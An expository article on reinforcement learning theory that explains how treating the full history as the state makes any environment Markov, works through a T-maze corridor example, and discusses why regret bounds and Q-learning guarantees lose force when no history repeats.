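# Making any environment Markov by treating the full history as the state

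## States, histories and the Markov property

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions in an environment that changes partly by chance and partly because of the agent's actions. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the present state and the agent's next action, not on how that state came about. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, rests on this assumption. Whether it holds depends on what counts as the state. It seems to fail in many real situations, such as when a doctor sees only a patient's temperature today and not the whole file, but it always holds if the state is the complete record of everything that has happened so far.

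### The loop of action and observation

In this model, an agent and an environment interact in steps numbered t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment then returns a numerical reward rₜ₊₁ and the next observation oₜ₊₁. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes*, Szepesvári (2023) compares the environment to a computer program with a single public function. The caller passes in an action and gets back an observation and a reward, but cannot see the program's internal variables.

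The *history* at step t is the complete record up to that point:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₁, o₁, a₁, r₂, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ, oₜ)

A *state* is whatever variable a model uses to describe the present situation when predicting what comes next. It can be the latest observation, a summary of the history, or a quantity the agent never sees. A state that suffices to predict the future is a *Markov state*. Szepesvári would reserve the word "state" for such variables, and complains that authors often use it for mere observations.

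A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. In its most general form it takes in the whole history and gives out an action, or a probability for each action. A simpler kind of policy looks only at the present state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A total over an endless future may be infinite, so authors commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

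V(s) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ = s]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. Other authors leave out the discount and use the average reward per step.

### The corridor

An agent at the start of a corridor sees a signal, left or right, chosen by a fair coin toss. On each of the next ten steps, it passes a lamp that shines red or green, chosen by another coin toss. The colors don't affect the rewards. One step after the tenth lamp, the agent reaches a fork that looks the same on every walk. Until then, it can only move forward. If it turns the way the signal pointed, it receives a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0.

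The positions run from 0, where the agent sees the signal, to 11, the fork. The five possible observations are the two signals, the two lamp colours and the fork. In the single version, the walk ends with the turn. In the repeated version, the turn takes the agent back to position 0, where a new toss of the coin sets the next signal.

This is a simplified form of the T-maze from Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). Bakker's agent saw a "road sign" at the start and earned 4 for the right turn at the junction and −0.1 for the wrong one. In a noisy variant, random numbers filled the observations along the corridor, much as the lamps do here. Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps, with ten training runs at each length. An agent built on long short-term memory, a neural network whose memory cells can hold information over long gaps, mastered the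 noise-free task in all ten runs at lengths up to 50. The task requires one bit of memory, yet a table-based learner with exactly one bit did worst of the three systems Bakker compared, and noise reduced its performance the most. The difficulty lies in learning which of the many observations to keep, since storing one bit is easy.

Researchers still use the T-maze. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes a version with a clue at the start and a channel of random integers in the observations. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend the T-maze as a first check on any learner with memory, because the best possible result for a corridor of length n is known beforehand to be 4γⁿ⁺¹.

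### The Markov property

States have the Markov property if, at every step and for every possible past,

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, r₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The left side is the probability of the next state and reward given everything up to now. The right side is the same probability given only the present state and action. The two are equal when earlier events add nothing to the prediction. A single frame of an Atari game usually fails this requirement because a still image does not show which way a ball is moving. Researchers commonly stack four consecutive frames and, as Tao and colleagues note, assume that the stack is enough.

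A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each state and action. An MDP has the Markov property, so some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that depends on the whole history. A planner can therefore search only among policies that depend on the current state.

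At the fork, the current observation is not a Markov state. Szepesvári gives a convenient way to prove such a failure, which is to find two pasts that end in the same observation and action but lead to different odds for what comes next. Two walks with identical lamps, one with a left signal and one with a right signal, meet this condition if the agent turns left at the end of both.

P(reward 1 | signal left, ten lamps, fork, turn left) = 1

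P(reward 1 | signal right, ten lamps, fork, turn left) = 0

The observation "fork" and the action "turn left" are the same in both lines, so they do not determine the reward. If the agent sees only the fork and turns left with probability q, its expected reward is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q. An agent that keeps its last eleven observations has only the fork and ten uninformative lamps, so its expected reward is still ½. With twelve observations, it also has the signal and can earn 1 every time. Bakker raised the same difficulty against methods that look back over a fixed number of steps.

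The result of checking the Markov property from data can depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that always obeys the signal turns left only after a left signal. In its data, every left turn at the fork brings a reward of 1, so the signal seems to add nothing to the prediction. The failure shows up only when an agent disobeys the signal. For this reason, Szepesvári says that an observation gives a Markov state only if the property holds under every policy that bases its choices on past information.

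Let the state be the pair (position, signal). Each step forward along the corridor increases the position by one and leaves the signal unchanged, so (3, left) leads to (4, left) with certainty. At (11, left), a left turn gives a reward of 1 and a right turn gives 0. At (11, right), these rewards are reversed. In the repeated version, either turn then leads to (0, left) or (0, right) with probability ½ each. These rules are complete, and none of them uses any other information about the lamp or earlier walks, so the pair is a Markov state under every policy.

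The pair also gives the correct probabilities for the next observation, which is red or green with equal probability until position 10 and always the fork after that. A model needs the signal to predict the reward at the fork with certainty, and the position to predict whether the next observation will be another lamp or the fork. The agent can work out both from its history by counting its steps and remembering the first observation.

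With twelve positions and two signals there are 24 states, and working backwards gives their values under the best policy. In the single version, each of the two fork states has value 1, the states one step earlier have value γ, and the starting states have value γ¹¹, or about 0.31 when γ = 0.9.

### Hidden state

The signal in the corridor is an example of hidden state, a fact about the environment that affects what happens next but is missing from the present observation. The standard model for hidden state is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each underlying state. The agent receives the observations but never the states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for this problem from operations research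 into artificial intelligence. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, a university lecture, give the example of an agent on a grid of 14 by 14 squares that sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares and the direction it faces, so a single view can fit many positions. Hidden state makes planning much harder. According to the same lecture, the planning problem for POMDPs with no time limit is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, even when given all the probabilities.

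A Markov state need not reveal what is hidden, however. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. A player who learns only whether the last shot hit has no Markov state, because the earlier shots matter too. A chart of all hits and misses so far is a Markov state for predicting what the player will see, even though the ships remain hidden, because earlier observations add nothing to the chart.

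### What theorems usually assume as well

Theorems about agents seldom assume only the Markov property. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent is enough to recover an approximate model of its environment. They assume that the environment is finite, stationary, communicating and fully observed, as well as Markov.

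An environment is *finite* if it has finitely many states and actions. The repeated corridor is finite, with 24 states and three actions (forward, left and right). An environment is *stationary* if its transition probabilities do not change with time. The corridor would stop being stationary if someone replaced the fair coin that determines the signal with a biased one after the hundredth walk. An environment is *communicating* if every state can be reached from every other state by some course of action. The repeated corridor is communicating because new signals keep coming, but the single version is not, because no action leads back from the fork.

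*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures this last property with a number called the diameter. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the shortest average time, and the diameter is the longest of these times. In the repeated corridor it is 35 steps. The slowest journey is from the start with one signal to the fork with the other, because the agent waits 24 steps on average for the other signal to come up and then walks 11 more. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. This matters because a learner has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some of them lead to bad states. If the diameter is finite, there is always a way back, and the quickest one takes no longer than the diameter on average.

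*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible in the same environment. Jaksch and colleagues define it over T steps as Tρ* minus the agent's total reward, where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve. In a communicating MDP, ρ* is the same from every starting state. A walk in the repeated corridor takes twelve steps, counting the turn, so ρ* is 1/12. Over 1,200 steps, the best policy collects 100 and an agent that turns at random collects about 50, so the random agent's regret is about 50. Its regret grows by half a point per walk on average as long as it keeps turning at random.

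A learning guarantee usually limits how fast regret can grow. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned. In any finite communicating MDP, the regret of the algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues grows, with high probability, roughly as the square root of T. They also relax stationarity by letting the environment change a limited number of times, and regret then grows faster, roughly as T to the power ⅔. In both cases the limit on regret is proportional to the diameter and to the number of states.

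## How the construction works and why it cannot fail

The pair of position and signal is a Markov state for the corridor, but choosing it requires knowing how the corridor works. The history-as-state construction doesn't need that knowledge and turns any environment into an MDP by treating each possible history as a separate state.

### Building the new MDP

The construction starts from a description of the environment that doesn't mention states. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, defines an environment by its actions, its observations and a function ρ. For every history h, action a and observation o, ρ(o | h, a) is the probability that o comes next. Here, an observation includes the reward that arrives with it, so ρ covers both.

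The new MDP keeps the old actions. Its states are all the finite histories, and it starts in a history that contains only the first observation. Taking action a in history h adds two entries to the record: the action and whatever observation follows. The action can therefore lead only to histories of the form (h, a, o), and each of these has the probability that the environment gives to o:

P(h′ | h, a) = ρ(o | h, a) if h′ = (h, a, o) for some observation o

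P(h′ | h, a) = 0 for every other history h′

The reward for the move is the one in the last entry of h′. For each h and a, the probabilities add up to 1 because the environment always returns exactly one observation.

Some agents never see their rewards. A control engineer, for example, may have to keep down a cost that depends on a quantity no instrument measures. The lecture notes *Problems with Partial Information* handle this by assigning to each history and action the average cost over everything the controller can't see, which makes the cost a function of the history too.

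### Why the Markov property always holds

Suppose the new MDP has passed through the states h₀, h₁, …, hₜ. Each of these histories is the beginning of the next one, so hₜ contains all the others, along with every action taken so far. Anyone who has hₜ can recover hₜ₋₁ by deleting the last action and observation, and can go on deleting until only h₀ is left. "The states so far were h₀, …, hₜ and the actions were a₀, …, aₜ₋₁" is therefore the same event as "the present state is hₜ". Probabilities that are conditional on the same event are equal, so

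P(hₜ₊₁ | h₀, a₀, h₁, a₁, …, hₜ, aₜ) = P(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

This is the Markov property. The proof uses no fact about the environment except that ρ exists. The equation holds exactly even if the environment has hidden state, long delays or rules that depend on events a million steps ago.

The new MDP is also stationary. In *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, Wang and Li (2025) recall that attaching the step number to the state is a standard way to remove an MDP's dependence on time. If the transition rule at step t is Tₜ, the states become pairs (t, s), and the single rule T((t, s), a) = Tₜ(s, a) applies at every step. A history needs no such label because its length already gives the step number.

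The history model of the repeated corridor therefore stays stationary even if a coin that gives "left" 70% of the time replaces the fair one after the hundredth walk. The agent reaches the fork for the hundredth time after 1,199 actions, so under a fixed rule, a turn at the fork leads to a left signal with probability 0.5 if the history contains fewer than 1,199 actions and 0.7 otherwise.

### The corridor as a tree of histories

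The single version of the corridor starts in one of two histories, (left) or (right). Each lamp doubles the number of possible histories, so there are 4 at position 1, 8 at position 2 and 2,048 at position 10. The fork looks the same on every walk, so there are 2,048 histories there as well. In total, the agent can be in 6,142 histories before it turns, compared with 24 states in the model that uses position and signal.

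If zero rewards are left out, the history after one step might be (left, forward, red). Moving forward again leads to (left, forward, red, forward, red) or (left, forward, red, forward, green), each with probability ½. At the fork, a left turn brings a reward of 1 in the 1,024 histories that begin with "left" and 0 in the other 1,024.

Two walks with identical lamps but different signals end in the same observation, but in the history model they end in different states. A left turn can therefore bring a different reward after each walk without breaking the Markov property.

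Working backwards from the fork gives the same values and best policy as in the smaller model. The history model just contains 1,024 copies of each fork state, one for each sequence of lamps.

Nguyen (2021), in *Converting POMDPs into MDPs Using History Representation*, points out that such a conversion produces an MDP whose transitions and rewards are very different from those of the original process, even though it can look like only a change of input. In the repeated corridor, with position and signal as the state, the agent goes round a loop of 24 states forever. With the history as the state, it never returns to an earlier state, and the number of possible histories grows from 8,192 at the start of the second walk to more than 33 million at the start of the third.

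### Where the idea comes from

Control theorists needed something like this construction because their instruments seldom measure everything that matters. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) addressed this problem. *Introduction*, a chapter of online course notes on such problems, credits Kwakernaak (1965) with the first informal definition of an "information state", a summary of the past that is good enough for choosing actions. The chapter's first example of an information state is the complete history.

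Other mathematicians never assumed the Markov property. Hinderer's *Validity of the optimality equation without topological assumptions* (1970), part of a book on non-stationary dynamic programming, studies the equation used to work backwards. Schäl's *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (1975) describes Hinderer's decision models as both non-stationary and non-Markovian.

*Problems with Partial Information* represents the history as an "information vector" Iₖ, which contains all measurements and control inputs up to step k. It grows by the rule Iₖ₊₁ = (Iₖ, yₖ₊₁, uₖ), where y is a measurement and u an input. The notes then treat Iₖ as the new state and apply the usual method of working backwards. They call the result "really difficult to use" because even the first calculation, at the last step, has to cover every possible record of measurements and inputs.

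*Introduction* deliberately takes the same approach. It first ignores efficiency and proves, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the lowest expected total cost in every history. It then looks for smaller states that lead to the same choices. The full-history construction is useful here because it defines the correct choices that a smaller state has to reproduce.

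*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) begins with the most general case, in which the agent is a function from the history to the next action, and the environment is a function from the history to the next observation and reward. It then introduces a *state map*, Φ, which assigns a state to each history. Histories with the same state count as the same situation. The history-as-state construction is the map Φ(h) = h, which gives every history its own state. Hutter calls it "always sufficient but not very useful", because the environment's behavior as a function of the whole history is hard or impossible to learn.

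*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives the condition that a map from histories to states must meet to produce an MDP. All histories mapped to the same state must give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. Using the full history as the state meets this condition automatically, because no two histories share a state.

Wang and Li also use the idea in reverse, making test problems for learning algorithms by mixing an ordinary MDP's earlier states into what the agent sees. They choose the mixture so that the complete history still determines the original state. The task stays the same, so any drop in an algorithm's performance comes from the need to remember the history and decode the state from it.

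### What the construction still needs

The proof requires the function ρ to give one fixed probability for each observation after each history and action. We can define ρ without knowing how the environment works. Van Roy describes an agent that tosses coins whose biases are unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. If a coin has come up 1 three times and 0 once, the probability that it comes up 1 on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or ⅔. This formula uses only the counts in the history, so it gives a valid ρ without the true bias.

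The probabilities may depend on the agent's policy only through what the agent has done. Suppose a prankster reads the agent's program before each walk and shows a false signal to any agent that usually obeys signals. An agent that obeys 90% of the time sees "left", turns left and gets nothing. An agent that obeys 10% of the time gets a true signal, so when it sees "left" and turns left, it gets 1. The histories and actions are identical but the rewards differ, so no single ρ describes both walks.

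The record must also hold every observation that the agent acted on. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The doctor sees how ill each patient is, but writes down only whether the patient got the drug and whether the patient recovered. The recovery rates in the record then depend on how the doctor decides whom to treat:

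| Doctor's policy | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat severe cases only | 50% | 80% |
| Toss a coin | 70% | 50% |
| Treat mild cases only | 90% | 20% |

For any one doctor, the equation in the proof still holds, because the incomplete record contains all its own earlier versions. But an MDP needs transition probabilities that are right under every policy, and no such probabilities exist for this record. A planner who relied on the first row would give up a drug that helps both groups of patients.

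The problem arises because the doctor acts on information she leaves out. If she had never seen how ill the patients were, her choices could not have depended on it, and the rates would have been 70% and 50% under any policy. Severity would then be an ordinary hidden state, which the construction handles by averaging. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns more generally that information missing from the history, even from long ago, can bias a learning algorithm. The same problem can arise when an agent built on a language model acts on a text and later deletes it from its context.

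### A choice of state, not a fact about the world

The construction works for every environment with a ρ and a complete record, so calling an environment Markov has no definite meaning until someone says what the states are. Van Roy treats the state as part of the agent's design, not part of the environment. In one of his examples, customers wait in a queue at a service station. Long waits in the past may have hurt the station's reputation, so the number of new arrivals can depend on the whole history. In that case, the same station lacks the Markov property if the state is the length of the queue but has it if the state is the full history.

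*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses "Markov violation" to mean a pattern in the observations, which noise or missing information can cause even when the underlying states remain Markov.

By contrast, the claim that some *particular* small state is Markov can be false, because it depends on how the environment actually behaves. Hutter gives the example of classical physics, in which the positions and velocities of objects at one moment are enough to predict their motion, as are their positions at two successive moments. A chess player who faces an opponent with a fixed strategy needs only the current position, but that is no longer enough if the opponent learns from earlier games.

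### Testing a proposed state

A small state can fail to be Markov, and data can provide evidence of this. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test for it in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. The test trains a forward learner to predict the next state from the current state and action, and a backward learner to predict the previous state and action from the current ones. It then multiplies the two learners' errors and averages the products over the data.

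If the state is Markov, this average should be close to zero. If the past contains clues that the present lacks, the two kinds of error tend to be correlated, and the average moves away from zero. Shi and colleagues repeat the calculation for different gaps between past and future and reject the Markov property if the largest result exceeds a threshold. They apply the learners to randomly chosen sines and cosines of the measurements so the test can detect many forms of dependence. If the state is Markov, the expected average is zero as long as one of the two learners is accurate, so the test tolerates errors in the other.

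Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose a state. They start with only the latest measurements, add one earlier step at a time, and stop when the test no longer rejects. In almost all their comparisons, the policies they learned from the resulting states had the highest value.

Suppose someone applied this procedure to the repeated corridor, with an agent that turns at random and rewards included in the observations. Given enough data, the test should reject every window shorter than twelve observations, the length needed to reach back from the fork to the signal. An agent that obeys the signal would be unsuitable, because Shi and colleagues require the agent to choose its actions using only information in the proposed state, and a short window leaves out the signal. The doctor's record breaks the same condition.

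For some environments, no fixed window is long enough. If the test keeps rejecting the Markov property even with many past steps included, Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign that the environment has hidden state. But longer windows make the test harder to carry out. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the test has to check whether past and future are independent given the state, which is especially difficult when the state consists of many continuous measurements. Each added step brings in more measurements, so a long window may pass only because there was too little data to reveal a failure.

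When the full history is the state, the test can never reject the Markov property. The backward learner can recover the previous state perfectly by deleting the last entries of the present one. Its error is therefore always zero, and so is the product of the two errors, whatever the data are. The test's formal conditions also fail, because Shi and colleagues assume that the states follow the same distribution at every step, but histories get longer with each step.

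### Four ways a theorem can lose force

A theorem is *empty* for an environment if we learn nothing about that environment from it, either because its assumptions cannot hold there or because its conclusion would be true of anything. Treating the history as the state can make a theorem empty, or at least much less useful, in four ways.

**When the state is the full history, assuming the Markov property rules out no environments.** Shi and colleagues prove that a planner in an MDP need only consider policies based on the present state. This is useful for the corridor with position and signal as the state, because the planner can ignore the lamps. But when the state is the history, every policy is based on the present state, as Van Roy notes. The theorem then establishes only that the best policy based on the history is as good as itself. More generally, a theorem that assumed only the Markov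 property would have to be true of every environment, so any conclusion that is true of some environments and false of others must rest on further assumptions.

**The construction can make another assumption of the same theorem impossible to satisfy.** Many theorems require the environment to be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, as well as Markov. The construction makes the environment Markov by lengthening the history at every step, so an agent can never return to a history it has left. The new MDP is therefore never communicating, and these theorems don't apply to it.

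**A regret bound can be weaker than what was already known.** Over 1,200 steps of the repeated corridor, regret can't exceed 100 on average, because the best policy collects 100 points and no policy collects fewer than 0. A proof that an agent's average regret is at most 5,000 would be correct, but it would give no reason to prefer that agent to one that always turns the wrong way. Bounds that grow with the number of states are prone to this problem because the construction creates so many states.

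**A condition may be impossible to check.** Suppose a theorem guarantees good results for any agent whose estimate of ρ(o | h, a) is within 0.1 of the truth after every history. Many agents fail this condition, and some may well meet it. But an agent that has walked the corridor for 300 steps will never be in the same history again. If the next lamp is red, that observation is its only direct evidence about the probability of red after that history, and it is consistent with both 0.5 and 0.9. To learn more, the agent would have to assume that some other histories are similar enough to count as the same situation.

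## Why learning guarantees fail when no history repeats

An agent can estimate how likely an outcome is by taking the same action in the same state many times and counting the results. If the state is the full history, the agent never visits the same state twice. Most learning guarantees for MDPs depend on such repetition, so they fail here. Some results about planning and the existence of a best policy still hold.

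### A tree with no way back

The histories form a tree because each one contains the whole path that led to it. If nothing restarts the environment and the record, the agent visits each history at most once, and it visits exactly one history of any given length.

In the repeated corridor, 2,048 histories lead to the first fork. The agent arrives with one of them, turns once, and can never find out what the other turn would have led to after the same history. At the second fork there are 8,388,608 possible histories, and the agent again gets one turn after one of them. Majeed and Hutter (2020) note in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* that the set of histories is infinite even if the actions, observations and rewards are finite in number. They add that an agent cannot learn optimal behavior in this general setting without further structure.

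### The Bellman equation on histories

Most learning algorithms for MDPs use the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. If V* is the value under the best policy, the equation for an ordinary MDP is

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV*(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and rewards r. The version for histories is

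V*(h) = maxₐ Σ ρ(o | h, a) [r + γV*(h, a, o)]

Here the sum runs over the possible next observations o, and r is the reward that arrives with o.

The two equations look alike, but they work differently in the repeated corridor. With position and signal as the state, let v be the value of standing at the start. The best policy earns 1 on the twelfth step and is then back at the start, so

v = γ¹¹ + γ¹²v

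The unknown v appears on both sides, and solving for it gives about 0.44 when γ = 0.9. With histories as states, the value of the history (left) is γ¹¹ plus γ¹² times the average value of the histories one walk longer. Those values are new unknowns, and their equations contain the values of histories two walks longer, and so on without end.

Hutter notes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that the equations for histories are not "self-consistency equations", because the history on the right of each equation is always longer than the one on the left. This rules out any learning algorithm that works by counting how often the agent visits each history. A reward at the fork corrects the agent's estimate of v in the small model, where the agent needs v again twelve steps later, but in the history model it corrects an estimate that the agent will never use again.

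Someone who already knows ρ can still calculate with the history equation. After five walks, discounting multiplies the remaining value by γ⁶⁰, or about 0.002, so they can stop there with little error. The equation fails only as a basis for learning ρ or V* from experience.

### Q-learning needs endless visits

*Q-learning* is a standard algorithm that learns from experience without building a model of the environment. In its tabular form, it keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes that one entry:

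new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learning rates meet two conditions. For every state and action, the rates used on successive visits must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. Each rate is less than 1, so the sums can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the theorem's most important condition and argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

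*The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997) calls the same condition "rather mild" for a finite set of states. In a finite communicating MDP, an agent can meet it by occasionally choosing an action at random. But no behavior can meet it in the tree of histories, because the agent visits each entry at most once.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the agent turns correctly at the first fork. The reward raises the entry for that history and turn from 0 to α. The entries for earlier histories on the same walk stay at 0, because the agent updated them before the reward came and never returns to them. At the second fork, the agent has a new history, and all the entries for it are still 0. After a million walks, the agent has updated about 12 million entries, but the entries for its next turn are still 0 and give it no basis for choosing.

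A neural network can carry over what it learns from one history to similar ones, but the Q-learning convergence theorem covers only values stored in a lookup table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### A regret bound with two infinite factors

The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues is proportional to the number of states, S, and the diameter, D. If there are A actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most

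34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

This bound is loose even for small environments. The repeated corridor has D = 35, S = 24 and A = 3. An agent that never earns anything there has a regret of T/12. With δ = 0.05, the bound stays above that for about the first 12 trillion steps.

With full histories as states, the number of states S is infinite, and so is the diameter D, because the history model is never communicating. Cutting off the tree of histories at a maximum length would make S finite, but D would still be infinite because the agent could not return to an earlier history.

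No algorithm can remove the dependence on D and S altogether. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, and for a wide range of sizes and diameters, some MDP makes the expected regret at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T). They describe later work by Bartlett and Tewari that replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, based on how much the starting state affects the total reward of an optimal policy. That quantity could stay small in the history model of the corridor, but the number of states remains in the bound. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still makes the same assumption, and it derives a limit on unavoidable regret that contains the number of state-action pairs and the cube of the diameter.

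### What resets change

A reset returns the environment to its start and begins a new record. With resets, each walk in the single version of the corridor is a separate *episode*, and a history from one episode can occur again in another. There are only 6,142 histories before the turn, so over an endless series of episodes each will recur infinitely often. Q-learning then converges, provided the agent keeps trying both turns. Watkins and Dayan's proof allows resets because each step of experience may start from a state unconnected with the one before.

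But convergence can take a very long time. Only two situations at the fork matter for the reward, signal left and signal right, so an agent that uses position and signal as its state can try both turns in both situations in as few as four episodes. An agent that treats every history as a separate state has to try both turns in 2,048 histories, which takes at least 4,096 episodes. Neither agent can choose the signal or the lamps, so some situations will come up more often than necessary, and both agents will need more than the minimum number of episodes on average.

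| | Position and signal | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| States at the fork, 10 lamps | 2 | 2,048 |
| Fewest episodes to try both turns in each | 4 | 4,096 |
| Average number of episodes needed | 5.5 | about 22,000 |
| States at the fork, 100 lamps | 2 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Fewest episodes to try both turns in each | 4 | about 5 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion episodes per second, reaching the last figure would take about 160 trillion years. Each extra lamp halves the chance that the next episode will repeat a given history, so resets help less and less as episodes get longer. *Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which deals with episodes of limited length, also treats the histories as too numerous to search fully.

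Resets also make the diameter, D, finite. If each turn at the fork starts a new record, the slowest trip between two states is from the start with one signal to a particular fork history with the other signal. Only one walk in 2,048 ends in that history, so the trip takes 24,587 steps on average, compared with 35 in the model with 24 states. The product of D and the number of states, S, is about 180,000 times larger than in that model. As a result, the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues falls below the regret of an agent that earns nothing only after more than 10²³ steps.

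Szepesvári's bound on the error of Q-learning is also much weaker when the history is the state. If R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common one, the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t to the power R(1 − γ), as long as that power is less than ½ and γ is greater than ½. For an agent that turns at random, R is ½ when the state is position and signal, and 1/2,048 when it is the history. When γ = 0.9, halving the bound takes about a million times as many steps in the small model and 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ times as many in the history model. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the error, actual learning may be much faster.

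In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) study agents that can't reset their environment, which has hidden state (a POMDP). They prove that every POMDP has an approximate reset strategy, a way of acting that brings the environment back to roughly the same condition. Their algorithms use this strategy to achieve a nearly optimal average reward in any connected POMDP. The learning time of one algorithm grows exponentially with a time horizon of an optimal policy but doesn't depend on the number of hidden states. The agent's history never repeats here either, but the proof works because the environment's hidden condition can recur. The history model doesn't guarantee that.

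People learn even though they cannot reset their lives. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this to their ability to ignore information irrelevant to the task. An artificial agent would use a state map to do the same.

### Is the trouble the Markov property or the number of states?

Michael Cohen's LessWrong forum post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* started a discussion of what finite MDPs are good for (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Cohen, a researcher, argued that their main benefit is that an agent need not evaluate the same plan twice. If two plans lead to the same state, the agent can look up the value it stored for that state the first time. Cohen doubted that this would matter much for an advanced agent, which would have to avoid examining most plans even once. The post suggested treating the whole history as the state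 and assuming that the agent plans with clever shortcuts.

A commenter asked whether the real problem was the Markov property. Cohen replied that treating the whole history as the state makes any environment Markov without loss of generality, and that a stronger objection would be to the finite number of states.

The corridor example supports Cohen on this point. Replacing its 24 states with full histories keeps the Markov property but makes stored values useless, because two different plans never lead to the same history. Cohen's alternative therefore loses the one benefit that finite MDPs have according to the post, unless the agent uses shortcuts that let it treat some histories as alike.

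One defender of finite MDPs argued that regret bounds are easier to prove for them and that some of the proofs and algorithms carry over to continuous state spaces. The defender also proposed combining finite MDPs with an algorithm that learns a state map. Cohen objected that regret bounds are unrealistic for a generally intelligent agent because no action in the real world can be undone. The answer was that some regret bounds require only that some actions be approximately reversible. Bounds for environments where every action is reversible can also serve as a sanity test, since an algorithm that fails in these easy environments is a poor candidate for harder ones, although passing is not enough.

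Another participant had used MDPs to study instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue similar means. This participant wrote that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little apparent benefit.

These are good reasons to prove theorems about finite MDPs. They don't justify applying such a theorem to an arbitrary environment by treating its histories as states, because the sanity test depends on reversibility, which histories lack.

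An agent has to visit a state to learn about it if it starts by assuming that what happens in one state has no bearing on any other. More informative starting assumptions could replace repeated visits and let the agent learn much faster. One reply in the exchange cited a regret bound by Osband and Van Roy that grows with a measure of the complexity of the agent's hypotheses, and this measure can be much smaller than the number of states.

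### Results that survive

A best policy can exist even when no history repeats. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that an environment has a best policy over histories if it has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights on future rewards have a finite sum. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait for t steps and then collect a single reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2). Without discounting, waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, so no policy is best. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent should wait two steps, for a discounted reward of about 0.61.

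Planning over a short, known horizon is also still possible if the planner knows ρ. It can work backwards through the tree, as in the single version of the corridor. With A actions and O observations, there are (A · O)ᵈ ways to continue a history for d steps, so the work grows exponentially with the horizon. A planner with a simulator can do less work by sampling a few outcomes of each action instead of listing them all. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the horizon, but it doesn't depend on the number of states, so sampling works even when there are infinitely many histories.

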